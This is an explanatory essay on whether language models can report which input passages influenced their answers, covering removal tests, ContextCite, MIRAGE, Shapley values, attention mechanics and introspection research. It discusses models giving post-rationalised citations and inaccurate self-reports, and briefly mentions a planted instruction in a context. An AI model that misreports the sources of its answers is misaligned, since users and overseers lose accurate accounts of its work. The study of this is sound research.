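# Can a language model know which parts of its input influenced its output?

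## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, should come next. People now have these models answer questions from material they supply, such as search results, a contract or a folder of reports. The context is all the text the model receives as input when it produces a word, including instructions, documents, tool results and the conversation so far. Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer without the context, using only its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. An answer may draw on both. A user can ask the model which it used, and the reply is called a source report.

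Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, illustrate the problem with a question almost any model can answer. They ask for the capital of France and supply a one-line document stating that it is Paris. The model answers "Paris", and it gives the same answer when the document is about the capital of Canada instead. When they then ask where the answer came from, the model names the document in the first conversation and its own knowledge in the second. The second reply is almost certainly right, since the document about Canada does not contain the answer. The first also sounds right, but it is harder to judge because the model would have said "Paris" even without the document.

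### Support and influence

A passage supports an answer if it states or implies the answer, whether or not the model used the passage. A passage influences an answer if the answer would have been different, or less likely, without it. Anyone can check support by comparing the passage with the answer. Influence depends on the model's computation, so the basic check is a removal test, which means running the model again without the passage. The French document supports "Paris", but it may only have made a near-certain word slightly more likely. Conversely, a passage on a related subject can lead the model to choose a word that the passage never states.

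Citations have the same ambiguity. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, imagine a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital and cites a document that says so. If the model produced "Berlin" from memory and then searched the documents for one that agreed, the citation is correct but is false as an account of how the answer arose. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was among those supplied, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on it.

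They looked for the habit in Command-R+, an older model that the company Cohere built to answer from documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as the actor's name "Carl Weathers", pasted it into a different document and asked the question again. When the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document came from an unrelated search, 57% if the model had rated it relevant but left it uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. So matching words can lead the model to cite a document. The paper's summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness claims more than this, because the percentage applies to altered documents, not to the model's ordinary citations. A relevant document with the right name pasted in may also come close to supporting the claim.

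A measurement of influence can mislead when the document and the model's weights contain the same fact. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes passages that support an answer but score low on influence because the model draws the same information from its weights. The score alone doesn't distinguish these passages from irrelevant ones. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) ask only which source was dominant. This narrower question is easier to answer, but a single label of "context" or "knowledge" hides any overlap between the two.

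### How a transformer produces a word

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of longer ones, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the bottom of the stack, the vector at "France" encodes little more than the word. Further up, it may also encode that the word belongs to a question about a capital.

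Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately, and attention, which moves information between positions through many small units called heads. At every position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, which represents what information would be useful there; a key, which represents what information the position holds; and a value, which is the content to pass on. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It then adds a weighted sum of the values from those positions to the current position, with more weight on closer matches.

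In an online explanation of transformers, Levinstein uses the example of a text that mentions "Dr. Hilty" and later repeats "Dr." In the first layer, a head at "Hilty" attends to the previous token and copies the information that "Dr." came before into the vector at "Hilty". In the second layer, the query at the new "Dr." matches the key at "Hilty", which now includes that information, and the head copies "Hilty" forward as the likely next word. The earlier mention of "Dr. Hilty" therefore influences the prediction in two steps.

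Attention lets a position draw on earlier positions but never on later ones, and what one layer writes becomes available to other positions only from the next layer up. The essay *information flow in transformers* compares this to a computer program in which each segment of code can reach only part of the program's memory. This matters a great deal for source reports because, when the document comes before the question, the vectors over the question depend on the document but the document's vectors cannot depend on the question. For example, the vectors over "What is the capital of France?" differ depending on whether the question follows a sentence about Paris or one about Ottawa.

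At the last position, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token it could produce next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the layers again for the new position, repeating this until the answer is complete. The vectors at earlier positions do not change when new tokens arrive, so the software stores the key and value vectors from every layer in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Later positions can access the earlier text only through these stored vectors. When a user asks where an answer came from, the cache already holds entries for the document, the question and the answer. A person reading the text does not see these entries, although the same model could recompute them from it.

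### Four ways to produce a source report

Afendulev and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms that could produce a source report, and research on models that predict their own behaviour suggests a fourth.

The model could read the document again. When asked the source question, it would use attention to compare the document with its answer and report "context" if they agree. This would produce exactly the two replies in the France example. But this method only detects whether the document supports the answer, so the model would credit a supporting document even if it had not influenced the answer.

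Alternatively, the model could judge whether it already knew the answer. "Paris" fits what it learned in training and "Tokyo" does not, so a model that has just named Tokyo as the capital of France can infer that something in the context led it to say so. The model cannot tell the two France conversations apart with this method alone, because the answer and the stored knowledge are the same in both. The method should work best for facts that were not in its training text, such as a figure from this morning's meeting.

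In a more demanding method, the model works out afresh what it would have said without the passage and compares that with what it did say. This is a removal test that the model performs internally, and it addresses influence directly. For the document about Paris, it should show that the passage made little difference. But the model has to predict an output it never produced, and the prediction may be wrong.

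The remaining possibility is that the original computation left a record. The cached vectors for the question and the answer may carry some sign of where the answer came from, which Afendulev and colleagues call a source trace, and attention could retrieve it later. In their controlled setting, the model's reports do follow this cached state. But Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the trace marks that the document offered evidence, that the model used it, or both. If it marks only that the document offered evidence, a model that reads the trace accurately is still reporting support rather than use.

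A single correct report is compatible with all four methods, and a model may combine them.

Psychologists met the same difficulty in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. The right-most pair was chosen almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its effect when the interviewers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by remembering how they made it, so they are right when the real cause is a plausible one. In another experiment, subjects rated a job applicant and said how five facts about her had affected their ratings. Observers who had only a summary of those facts gave nearly the same account, with the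 same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore wanted to speak of awareness only when a person's report is more accurate than an observer's. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can pass this test. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films and then stated how much each of nine attributes had counted. The stated weights correlated with the weights that best explained the choices, at 0.57 to 0.86 on average, and participants were more accurate than observers who had seen every choice. These findings may conflict partly because the researchers asked about different things. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics test people on the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection concerns the process itself.

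### What would count as introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives the most permissive definition of introspection. A model's report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do, and they attributed the whole account to imitation of human writers. They also asked it to write a sentence and say whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token, was high or low. At a high setting, Gemini wrote a strange line about stampeding hordes, remarked on its strangeness and answered "high". They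 count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer.

On this definition, an accurate report based on a source trace qualifies. A report based on re-reading the document or checking the answer against stored knowledge qualifies only sometimes. If the document names Tokyo and the model answers "Tokyo", the answer shows that the document prevailed over the weights, and a model that infers the source from its own answer is in the same position as Gemini was with its odd sentence. When the document and the weights both favour "Paris", the answer is the same whichever source prevailed, so the model can't infer the source from it.

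Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the definition is too broad. A person who wakes up, looks at a thermometer reading that someone took during the night and correctly concludes that they have a fever has not introspected. Song and colleagues require a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This is a version of privileged access, which means that a model has information about itself that an observer of the same text lacks. When they repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google, the models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real temperature setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another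 model's. Re-reading the document does not meet Song and colleagues' standard, because any other reader could do it. Judging what was already known comes a little closer when the fact is obscure, because models differ in what they have learned.

Researchers disagree about whether a model that works out the answer afresh has privileged access. Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, rules out a model that merely simulates itself and observes the result, because a second model with access to the first could run the same simulation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that a model which simulates its own processing has privileged access. The answer depends largely on whether the outsider can run the model, and so repeat the exercise, or has only the conversation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, would keep "introspection"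 for access to internal states and call the prediction of one's own responses "self-modelling".

Lindsey sets four criteria. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend causally on the state it describes. Third, that dependence must run inside the model and not through text the model has already written. Fourth, the model must represent the state as its own before or while reporting it. A report based on a source trace could meet the first three. The fourth is much harder to establish, because a cached signal might lead directly to the word "context" without the model representing its own processing. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence on this point for the models in that study.

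Singh and colleagues' central condition is similar. They require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own task-related representations, and they argue that accuracy cannot prove this is happening. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal quantity passes a threshold could be highly reliable without monitoring the model's representations as such. On their account, a model that simulates itself does not meet this condition, and a model that reads a source trace may not either.

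A user who wants to know whether a document shaped an answer doesn't need the model to perform second-order computation. Privileged access matters more in practice because, as Song and colleagues point out, a self-report without it is no different from an external evaluator's verdict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for such access in models as mixed.

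## What it means for a passage to have influenced a word

To judge a source report, researchers need a measure of influence that does not rely on the model's own account. The removal test supplies one. Take a context C, a question q, and the words of the answer so far, after which the model gives the next word w some probability. The influence of passage s on w is the difference between this probability and the one the model gives w without s:

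influence of s on w = p(w | C, q, answer so far) − p(w | C without s, q, answer so far)

If "Tokyo" has a probability of 0.90 with a document and 0.01 without it, the document's influence on that word is 0.89. A negative value would mean the document made the word less likely.

Most answers are longer than one token. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens to get the probability of the whole answer, then measures how much the logarithm of that probability falls when a passage is removed. A fall of 2.3 means the answer has become ten times less likely.

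Measuring a passage's influence on one sentence of an answer while holding the earlier sentences fixed can hide influence. Suppose the context gives a man's year of birth, and a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the passage is removed, the second sentence is still likely because the first implies it. The passage affected the age only through words the model had already written. So a passage can have almost no influence on a word by this measure and still have decided the answer that contains it.

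The probability of an exact wording also depends on style. If a passage leads the model to write "the French capital, Paris" instead of "Paris", it has a large influence on the sentence without affecting the fact. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* therefore counts a passage as important only if it helps the model answer correctly. Another solution is to have the model answer again without the passage and compare the two answers.

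### A rule for labelling passages

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, turn this comparison into a yes-or-no label, which they use to grade models' own statements about what they relied on. Each piece of information they test, such as a user's suggestion or a search result, points to a known answer. They sample one answer with the piece present and four without it. The piece is influential if the original answer matches the known answer and at most one of the four reruns does. It is non-influential if the original answer does not match, or if at least three reruns do. They leave the piece unscored if the original answer and exactly two reruns match, which happened for 1–6% of user suggestions.

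Four reruns are a small sample. If a model gives the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion, the rule has a 31% chance of labeling the suggestion influential, a 31% chance of labeling it non-influential and a 38% chance of leaving it unscored. Few cases in Zhou and colleagues' data were this close, and they estimate that 97–98% of labels would stay the same with a fresh set of reruns. On a separate set of questions, they also sampled eight answers with each suggestion and eight without it. Suggestions labeled influential raised the rate of the suggested answer by more than 0.8 on average, while those labeled non-influential raised it by less than 0.1.

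Some errors come from misjudging whether two answers match. One question was what "keep fallin' on my head" in the Burt Bacharach song, and the user suggested "raindrops". Without the suggestion, the model answered "rain" three times and "raindrops" once. The language model that compared the answers counted only one match, so the suggestion was classified as influential even though the model hardly needed it.

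The rule is also narrower than the removal test. A wrong suggestion can change the model's answer by prompting a correction. Removing the suggestion would then change the answer, but the rule labels the suggestion non-influential because the answer does not match it.

A label can also misdescribe the run that produced the answer. Zhou and colleagues write that a single response can rely on information that the model usually does not need. In one case, the model did not recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" in the question and wrote in its reasoning that it would go with the search result. But three of the four reruns without the search result gave the same answer, so the search result was labelled non-influential.

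Chance accounts for some of this gap, because the software uses random numbers to pick each token and a rerun draws new ones. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes an intervention, which shows what the model tends to write after a change, from a counterfactual, which is what the same run would have written. Its method infers random numbers that would have produced the original text and reuses them in the altered run. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) also reuses the original random numbers, and its method keeps the original token unless that token's probability has fallen relative to another's. Both methods still have to run the model on the altered input.

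### Random removals and internal gradients

Testing passages one at a time takes one run per passage and reveals nothing about combinations. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes about half the context at random, many times over. It first cuts the context into sources, usually sentences, and flips a fair coin for each one to decide whether it stays. For each altered context it computes the probability p of the original answer and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. It then fits a linear model to the results:

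predicted value = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here d is the number of sentences, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i.

Ordinary regression cannot determine the weights when there are fewer runs than sentences. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so pushes most of them to zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and the method used 32 runs and found that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and news summaries, scores from 32 runs predicted the effects of further random removals better than attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning did.

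A passage can receive large attention weights without influencing the answer. Attention carries information from the passage toward the answer, but later layers can discard it. Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, trained small transformers on lists of records in which the same entry appeared several times and only the last version counted. In every example, the blocks of text that received most of the attention included at least one outdated record, although the answer did not depend on it.

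MIRAGE, a method from *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), uses gradients instead. It first finds the words in the answer that depend on the context. At each position, it computes the model's probabilities for every possible next token with all the documents and with none of them, then measures how much the two distributions differ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It keeps the tokens where this difference is unusually large.

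For each of these tokens, MIRAGE then finds the token the model would have generated without the documents. Suppose the answer has "Tokyo" where the model would otherwise have written "Paris". MIRAGE computes p("Tokyo") − p("Paris") with the documents back in place, then takes the gradient of this difference with respect to the vector of each context token. The gradient measures how sensitive the difference is to a tiny change in that vector. MIRAGE cites the documents containing the tokens with the largest gradients.

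Using gradients avoids a separate run for every document, but a gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, and removing a document is a large one. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, call gradients very noisy and got weaker results from them than from removals. In tests across five languages, MIRAGE's better settings matched human annotators' judgements 83–87% of the time on average. But the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so this agreement is weak evidence that the method measures influence.

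### Two passages that say the same thing

Repetition causes a deeper difficulty, which better measurement does not remove. Suppose that passages A and B both state X, and that the model gives X these probabilities:

| Passages in the context | Probability of X |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.95 |
| B only | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.97 |

The model sees both passages and answers X. Which passage drove the answer?

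One defensible answer is that neither passage influenced the word. Removing A lowers the probability by only 0.02, and so does removing B. Zhou and colleagues' rule would classify each passage as non-influential about 99% of the time. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) defend a score of this kind, which credits a passage only with information that the rest of the context lacks. They imagine a person who asks the way to a café and hears "left" from two people in turn. They think the first adviser should get the credit and the second almost none. But their formula ignores who spoke first, and they prove that it gives two exact duplicates zero each.

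One could just as reasonably reply that A and B caused X together, since removing both lowers its probability by 0.92. Philosophers and computer scientists who study causation know this pattern well. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that a simple "but for" test fails when changing any single candidate leaves the outcome unchanged. The framework builds on a definition by Halpern and Pearl under which a cause can consist of several facts. Under that definition, the pair is the cause of X and neither passage is a cause alone. Allchin found something similar by experiment. When the context contained several copies of a record, hiding one changed nothing, and no one could tell from the answer which copy the model had used. But it was still possible to measure which copies would each have been enough.

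The remaining reply is that each passage did half. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Add the passages to an empty context in every possible order, note how much each one raises the probability when it arrives, and average. Passage A adds 0.90 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes after B:

Shapley value of A = ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.97 − 0.95) = 0.46

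B also gets 0.46, and the two shares add up to the full 0.92.

These shares can be the same whether either passage would be enough or both are needed. Wang and colleagues give an example where both are needed: "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" together show that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither does alone. If the probability of that conclusion were 0.05 with one sentence or none and 0.97 with both, each sentence would again get 0.46, although removing either would now lower the probability by 0.92. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) raises a related objection about two AI models with identical outputs, which each get half the credit even though either could be removed without loss.

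Shapley shares also depend on where one passage ends and the next begins. Suppose A states X in two sentences and a researcher treats them as separate passages. If all three passages are interchangeable, each gets a third of the 0.92, and A's total share rises from 0.46 to 0.61 even though its text hasn't changed. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) shows the same effect for people who supply data. If the data are valuable only when all the parts are present, a contributor with a half share can claim two thirds by splitting a dataset in two.

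ContextCite also fits this example poorly. A linear model fitted to all four rows of the table, without the LASSO penalty, gives A and B equal weights. It predicts a probability of 0.99 with both passages, 0.83 with one and 0.17 with neither, so it exaggerates the effect of removing one passage and understates the effect of removing both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that linearity may fail when many sources repeat the same information, and suggest checking the model's predictions against some extra removals.

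Which of the three replies is right depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to shorten the context needs to know that either passage can be removed, but not both. An investigator may care more about the effect each passage would have alone. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a context contains the true release date of a television series and a planted instruction to output that date. Removing the instruction changes little because the true statement remains, but the instruction alone would have produced the answer.

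### Reinforcement and awkward removals

The model's weights can have the same effect as passage B. Deleting the document about Paris, for example, does not remove what the model learned about Paris in training, so the answer may not change. Zhou and colleagues therefore use "non-influential" to mean that the answer did not measurably change. The document may still have reinforced that answer inside the model.

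*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests this by comparing attribution scores before and after training models on a set of documents. Four methods, including ContextCite, each ranked the same passages quite differently after training, with an overlap of 0.34–0.56 between the two rankings, where 1 means identical. The scores also did no better than chance at distinguishing passages the model had trained on from new ones. The paper treats the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer does so whether or not the model has already learned it. But if influence is defined by the effect of removing a passage, the score should fall when the model no longer needs that passage, because influence depends on the model as well as the text.

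Removing a passage can also damage the rest of the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text stating that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John, so a test meant to remove one fact also changes another. Zhou and colleagues write that a user's suggestion is easy to remove cleanly, but a system prompt or a tool result in the middle of a longer task is not.

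Allchin's method blocks attention to the passage from everywhere outside it, at every layer. The text stays in place, so the other tokens keep their positions. In 200 checks on simple retrieval, this gave the same result as overwriting the record with filler. But a model can still change its approach when information is hidden. Some of Allchin's tasks required following a chain of records to a final value. When the rest of the chain was hidden, the model often copied the only value it could still see, which gave the right answer without the records it would normally have needed.

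### The cost of testing every combination

Exact answers soon become impractical to compute as the number of passages grows. With n passages there are 2ⁿ possible contexts, including the empty and full ones. That makes 4 for two passages, 1,024 for ten, and more than 10²⁹ for the 98 sentences about Antarctica. Testing those sentences one at a time takes 98 runs and testing every pair takes another 4,753, but even both sets of tests would miss a fact that appears three times.

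Researchers therefore use approximations. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up one-at-a-time removal, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in, but smaller stand-ins match the original model's scores less closely. For Shapley values, the usual shortcut is to sample random orders. Wang and colleagues note that sampling few orders gives poor estimates and sampling many takes a lot of computation, so they instead score large blocks of text, discard the lowest-scoring ones and split the rest until single passages remain. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that its approximation assumes documents are independent, although documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

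Producing and explaining an answer with ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as producing the answer alone, though the extra runs can happen in parallel. The number of runs needed grows mainly with the number of sentences that matter, and only slowly with the length of the context. Repetition weakens this advantage. If five sentences state the same fact and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all five are absent in only one run out of 32 on average, and that run provides most of the evidence that the fact mattered.

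All these methods compare the run that produced the answer with others that did not take place at the time. Even MIRAGE needs a run without the documents before it computes its gradients. In the example of A and B, the original run gives the 0.97, but the 0.95 and the 0.05 come from contexts that the model never received. Because influence depends on these other runs, a single run can contain at most an estimate of it. The model's weights and the text determine the missing numbers, so the model might approximate them, for instance from how familiar X is or how strongly the answer drew on A.

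## What the computation keeps and loses about where information came from

A model could estimate a passage's influence more easily if it had a record of how strongly its answer drew on that passage. Attention carries the passage's content to the answer, so the record would have to travel with that content or be rebuilt afterwards.

### How a head copies a fact

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, write a head's weighted sum of values for all positions at once:

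Attention(Q, K, V) = A · V, where A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

The matrices Q, K and V hold the query, key and value vectors of every position, and d is the number of entries in a query vector. To find the weights for one position, the head multiplies the matching entries of that position's query and each key, adds up the products and divides the total by √d. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

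Suppose a document states that the capital of France is Tokyo, and a user asks for the capital. Heads in earlier layers have added information to the vector at "Tokyo" that this word names France's capital. At the last position before the answer, a later head's query matches the key at "Tokyo" with a score of 5 and the keys at 20 other positions with a score of 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, "Tokyo" gets a weight of 148/168, or 0.88, and each other position gets 0.006. The weighted sum of the values is therefore mostly the value at "Tokyo". The head multiplies this sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream, which makes "Tokyo" a more likely next word. The "Dr. Hilty" example is the simplest case of this process, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls the head that does the final copying an induction head.

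The weight of 0.88 affected the sum, but the head passes on only the sum. The residual stream contains no list of positions and weights.

### When the source survives the sum

In a simplified example, passages A and B both state the answer, and an attention head reads one position in each. Each value vector has only two numbers, the first of which represents the answer.

| Values at A and B | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
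|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0.8) | (1, −0.8) |

With identical values, the head outputs (1, 0) whether it drew mainly on A or mainly on B, so no later layer can recover the source from this output. In the lower row, the second number differs between the passages, and the head's second output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The sign of that output shows which passage had more weight. A model can therefore determine from a head's output which passage the head drew on only if the values indicate which passage they came from.

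Even with marks, only limited detail can survive. If a third passage has the value (1, 0), weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give the output (1, 0), and so do weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Brunner and colleagues prove more generally that once a text has more than a certain number of tokens, roughly the length of a head's value vectors, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. This is because there are more unknown weights than numbers to determine them. In BERT, the older model they studied, value vectors have 64 numbers, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the output.

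Recording a coarser fact, such as how much of the weight fell on the document, takes far fewer numbers. If every token in the document had a 1 in the second place and every other token had a −1, the second number in the output would be 2p − 1, where p is the document's share of the weight. That one number would distinguish "mostly the document" from "mostly something else", however long the text. The proof rules out recovering every weight from the output, but the output could still contain a simple trace of whether the context supplied the content.

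Models do add related marks. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) found that they link two items that belong together by adding a vector, called a binding ID, to the activations of both. If a text says that Box Z contains coffee and then lists the contents of other boxes, "Box Z" and "coffee" share one ID and the next pair shares another. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a part of the activations that encodes the order in which items appear. Changing that part changed which item the model retrieved.

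These marks help a head find the right item, but the head need not copy them to the answer along with the item's content. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes three ways of finding the item: by the position of its group in the text, by the name the question mentions, or by a pointer to the item itself. A pointer to a position would keep some information about where the item was, but a pointer to the item "Tokyo" would presumably match two copies of the word equally well.

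Exactly equal values are also an idealisation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts produce different vectors at the last position for almost every setting of a transformer's weights. They also compared billions of pairs of vectors in six models and found no identical pair. Two texts can still produce the same vector if two vocabulary items have identical starting vectors or if the software rounds the model's numbers. In principle, then, the final vector identifies the whole input, including which passages were in it.

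But this result concerns the text, which is already in the model's context, and does not show how much each part of the text mattered. The model also may not be able to use the differences between vectors. The recovery method of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the vectors from every position in a layer, and it tries one vocabulary item after another until the computed vector matches the observed one. They leave efficient recovery from only the final vector to future work. A model writing a source report does not perform this search. It can use only the differences that its trained heads and feed-forward networks respond to.

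### What later positions can read

The cache holds keys and values, but not the old queries or attention weights. When a user asks where "Tokyo" came from, the model computes new queries and weights at the new positions and cannot look up the earlier weight of 0.88.

Later positions can still read some of what that head contributed, because the head added its output to the residual stream and the layers above computed their keys and values from the result. If the model has 36 layers and the copying happens in layer 30, the copied content can affect the cached keys and values of layers 31 to 36 at that position. Later positions can read these entries only with their own heads in layers 31 to 36, so few layers remain in which to turn what they read into the word "context". What the last layer adds never enters the cache, because no layer above it computes keys and values. It affects later positions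 only through the token that the software picks.

Any trace of the copying is at the position before "Tokyo", where the model predicts the word. "Tokyo" then enters the next position as an ordinary input token, with the same starting vector it would have if the model had recalled it or the user had typed it. In later layers, attention heads can add information to that vector from the document and from the preceding position.

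The document's keys and values stay available in every layer, so the model can easily re-read the document and check that it supports the answer. But any trace of the original computation has to survive in a much smaller set of entries.

### The argument from the number of routes

Some people argue that this channel is wide enough to settle whether models can introspect. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a version of the argument as a test document, which they showed to a model before asking about its internal states. It describes two directions in which information moves: up through the layers at one position, and across to later positions through the cache. To get from one point to another that is n layers higher and m positions later, information can make its upward and sideways moves in any order. The number of orders is

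C(m + n, n) = (m + n)! / (m! n!)

This gives 3 for one layer and two positions, and about 30 million for 10 layers and 20 positions. The document concludes that it is wrong to say language models cannot in principle introspect on their earlier states.

That conclusion is correct. Later computation does receive information from earlier internal states, not only from the visible text. But the number of routes depends only on the model's size and the length of the text, so a transformer with random weights has as many as a trained one of the same size. The routes also share the same fixed-length vectors, so 30 million routes do not carry 30 million separate messages. And if the values at A and B are both (1, 0), every route that starts from the head's output carries the same (1, 0). The argument shows that a channel exists, but not that the model stores information about its sources there or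 uses what the channel carries.

The experiment itself offers better evidence. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with 64 layers, and added a vector for one concept, such as "death" or "programming", to layers 21–42 while the model processed the first part of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, so that only the cache could carry the change forward. The injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% without the document and from 0.8% to 39.9% with it. The model's internal activations also carried up to 1.66 bits of information, out of a possible 3.17, about which of nine concepts had been added.

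Later positions can pick up an earlier internal change from the cache, and that change can affect what the model reports. But the document's effect on the answers is not evidence for its reasoning. When the question mentioned only a concept that might seem salient, meaningless filler of the same length gave the highest balanced accuracy, 84%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered balanced accuracy from 75% to 38%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also accept that the injected concept may persist in the cache and affect the answer without the model monitoring its own states.

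An injected concept is a strong, artificial mark, but copying "Tokyo" from a document may leave a weak mark or none. Cache transplants test ordinary answers more directly, by replacing part of one run's cache with the same part of another's.

### Retrieval heads and attention weights

Researchers have had more success finding the parts of a model that bring in content from the context. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified a small set of retrieval heads using a test in which one relevant sentence, the "needle", is placed in a long irrelevant text. A head scores a point when the model writes a word from the needle and the head's largest weight is on that same word in the needle, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) explains. The highest-scoring heads usually make up less than 5% of the total, according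 to *DySCO* (2026).

This test counts only literal copying, so it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason from it. Other criteria pick out different heads. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) found that only 5 of the top 20 retrieval heads in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were also among the top 20 "contextual" heads, which it describes as controlling the model's overall attention. Which retrieval heads are active can also change within a single answer, and *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identifies them separately for each new token.

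Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, separate where a head reads from what it writes. For each position j, they calculate how far the head pushes the model toward the correct answer:

contribution of j = weight on j × (answer direction · output matrix · value at j)

The answer direction is the vector that the model uses to score the answer word at the end of its computation. In one illustration, two attention heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a text from which the model must infer the name "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the score for "Yuki", while the other gives it a weight of only 0.08 and adds 1.3.

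Gema and colleagues tested whether the heads they selected do the retrieving by replacing each head's query with an average one, so that the head no longer responded to the particular question. Altering 50 of these heads in Qwen3-8B reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0.000 on questions that require inference from the needle. Altering 50 heads chosen for literal copying reduced it only to 0.292. With the selected heads altered, recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic stayed at their normal level, so these heads were not just generally important.

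Gema and colleagues also disabled heads that pushed toward the answer mainly from positions outside the needle, and performance barely changed. This control addresses the objection that disabling any heads that push toward an answer would make it less likely. The evidence is stronger for the heads as a group than for individual heads. When they ranked heads in Qwen3-8B by a separate causal test, only two of the top ten were the same.

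As the Eiffel Tower case shows, attention weight is a poor measure of influence partly because a large weight on a value irrelevant to the answer has little effect on it. Some heads also put most of their weight on the first token of a text regardless of its content, a pattern called an attention sink. Brunner and colleagues found that middle layers in BERT similarly gave large weights to tokens that separate sentences. When they removed the component of the weights that could not affect the output, the peak at these tokens disappeared. The remainder, which they call effective attention, can include negative weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights nonnegative and summing to one.

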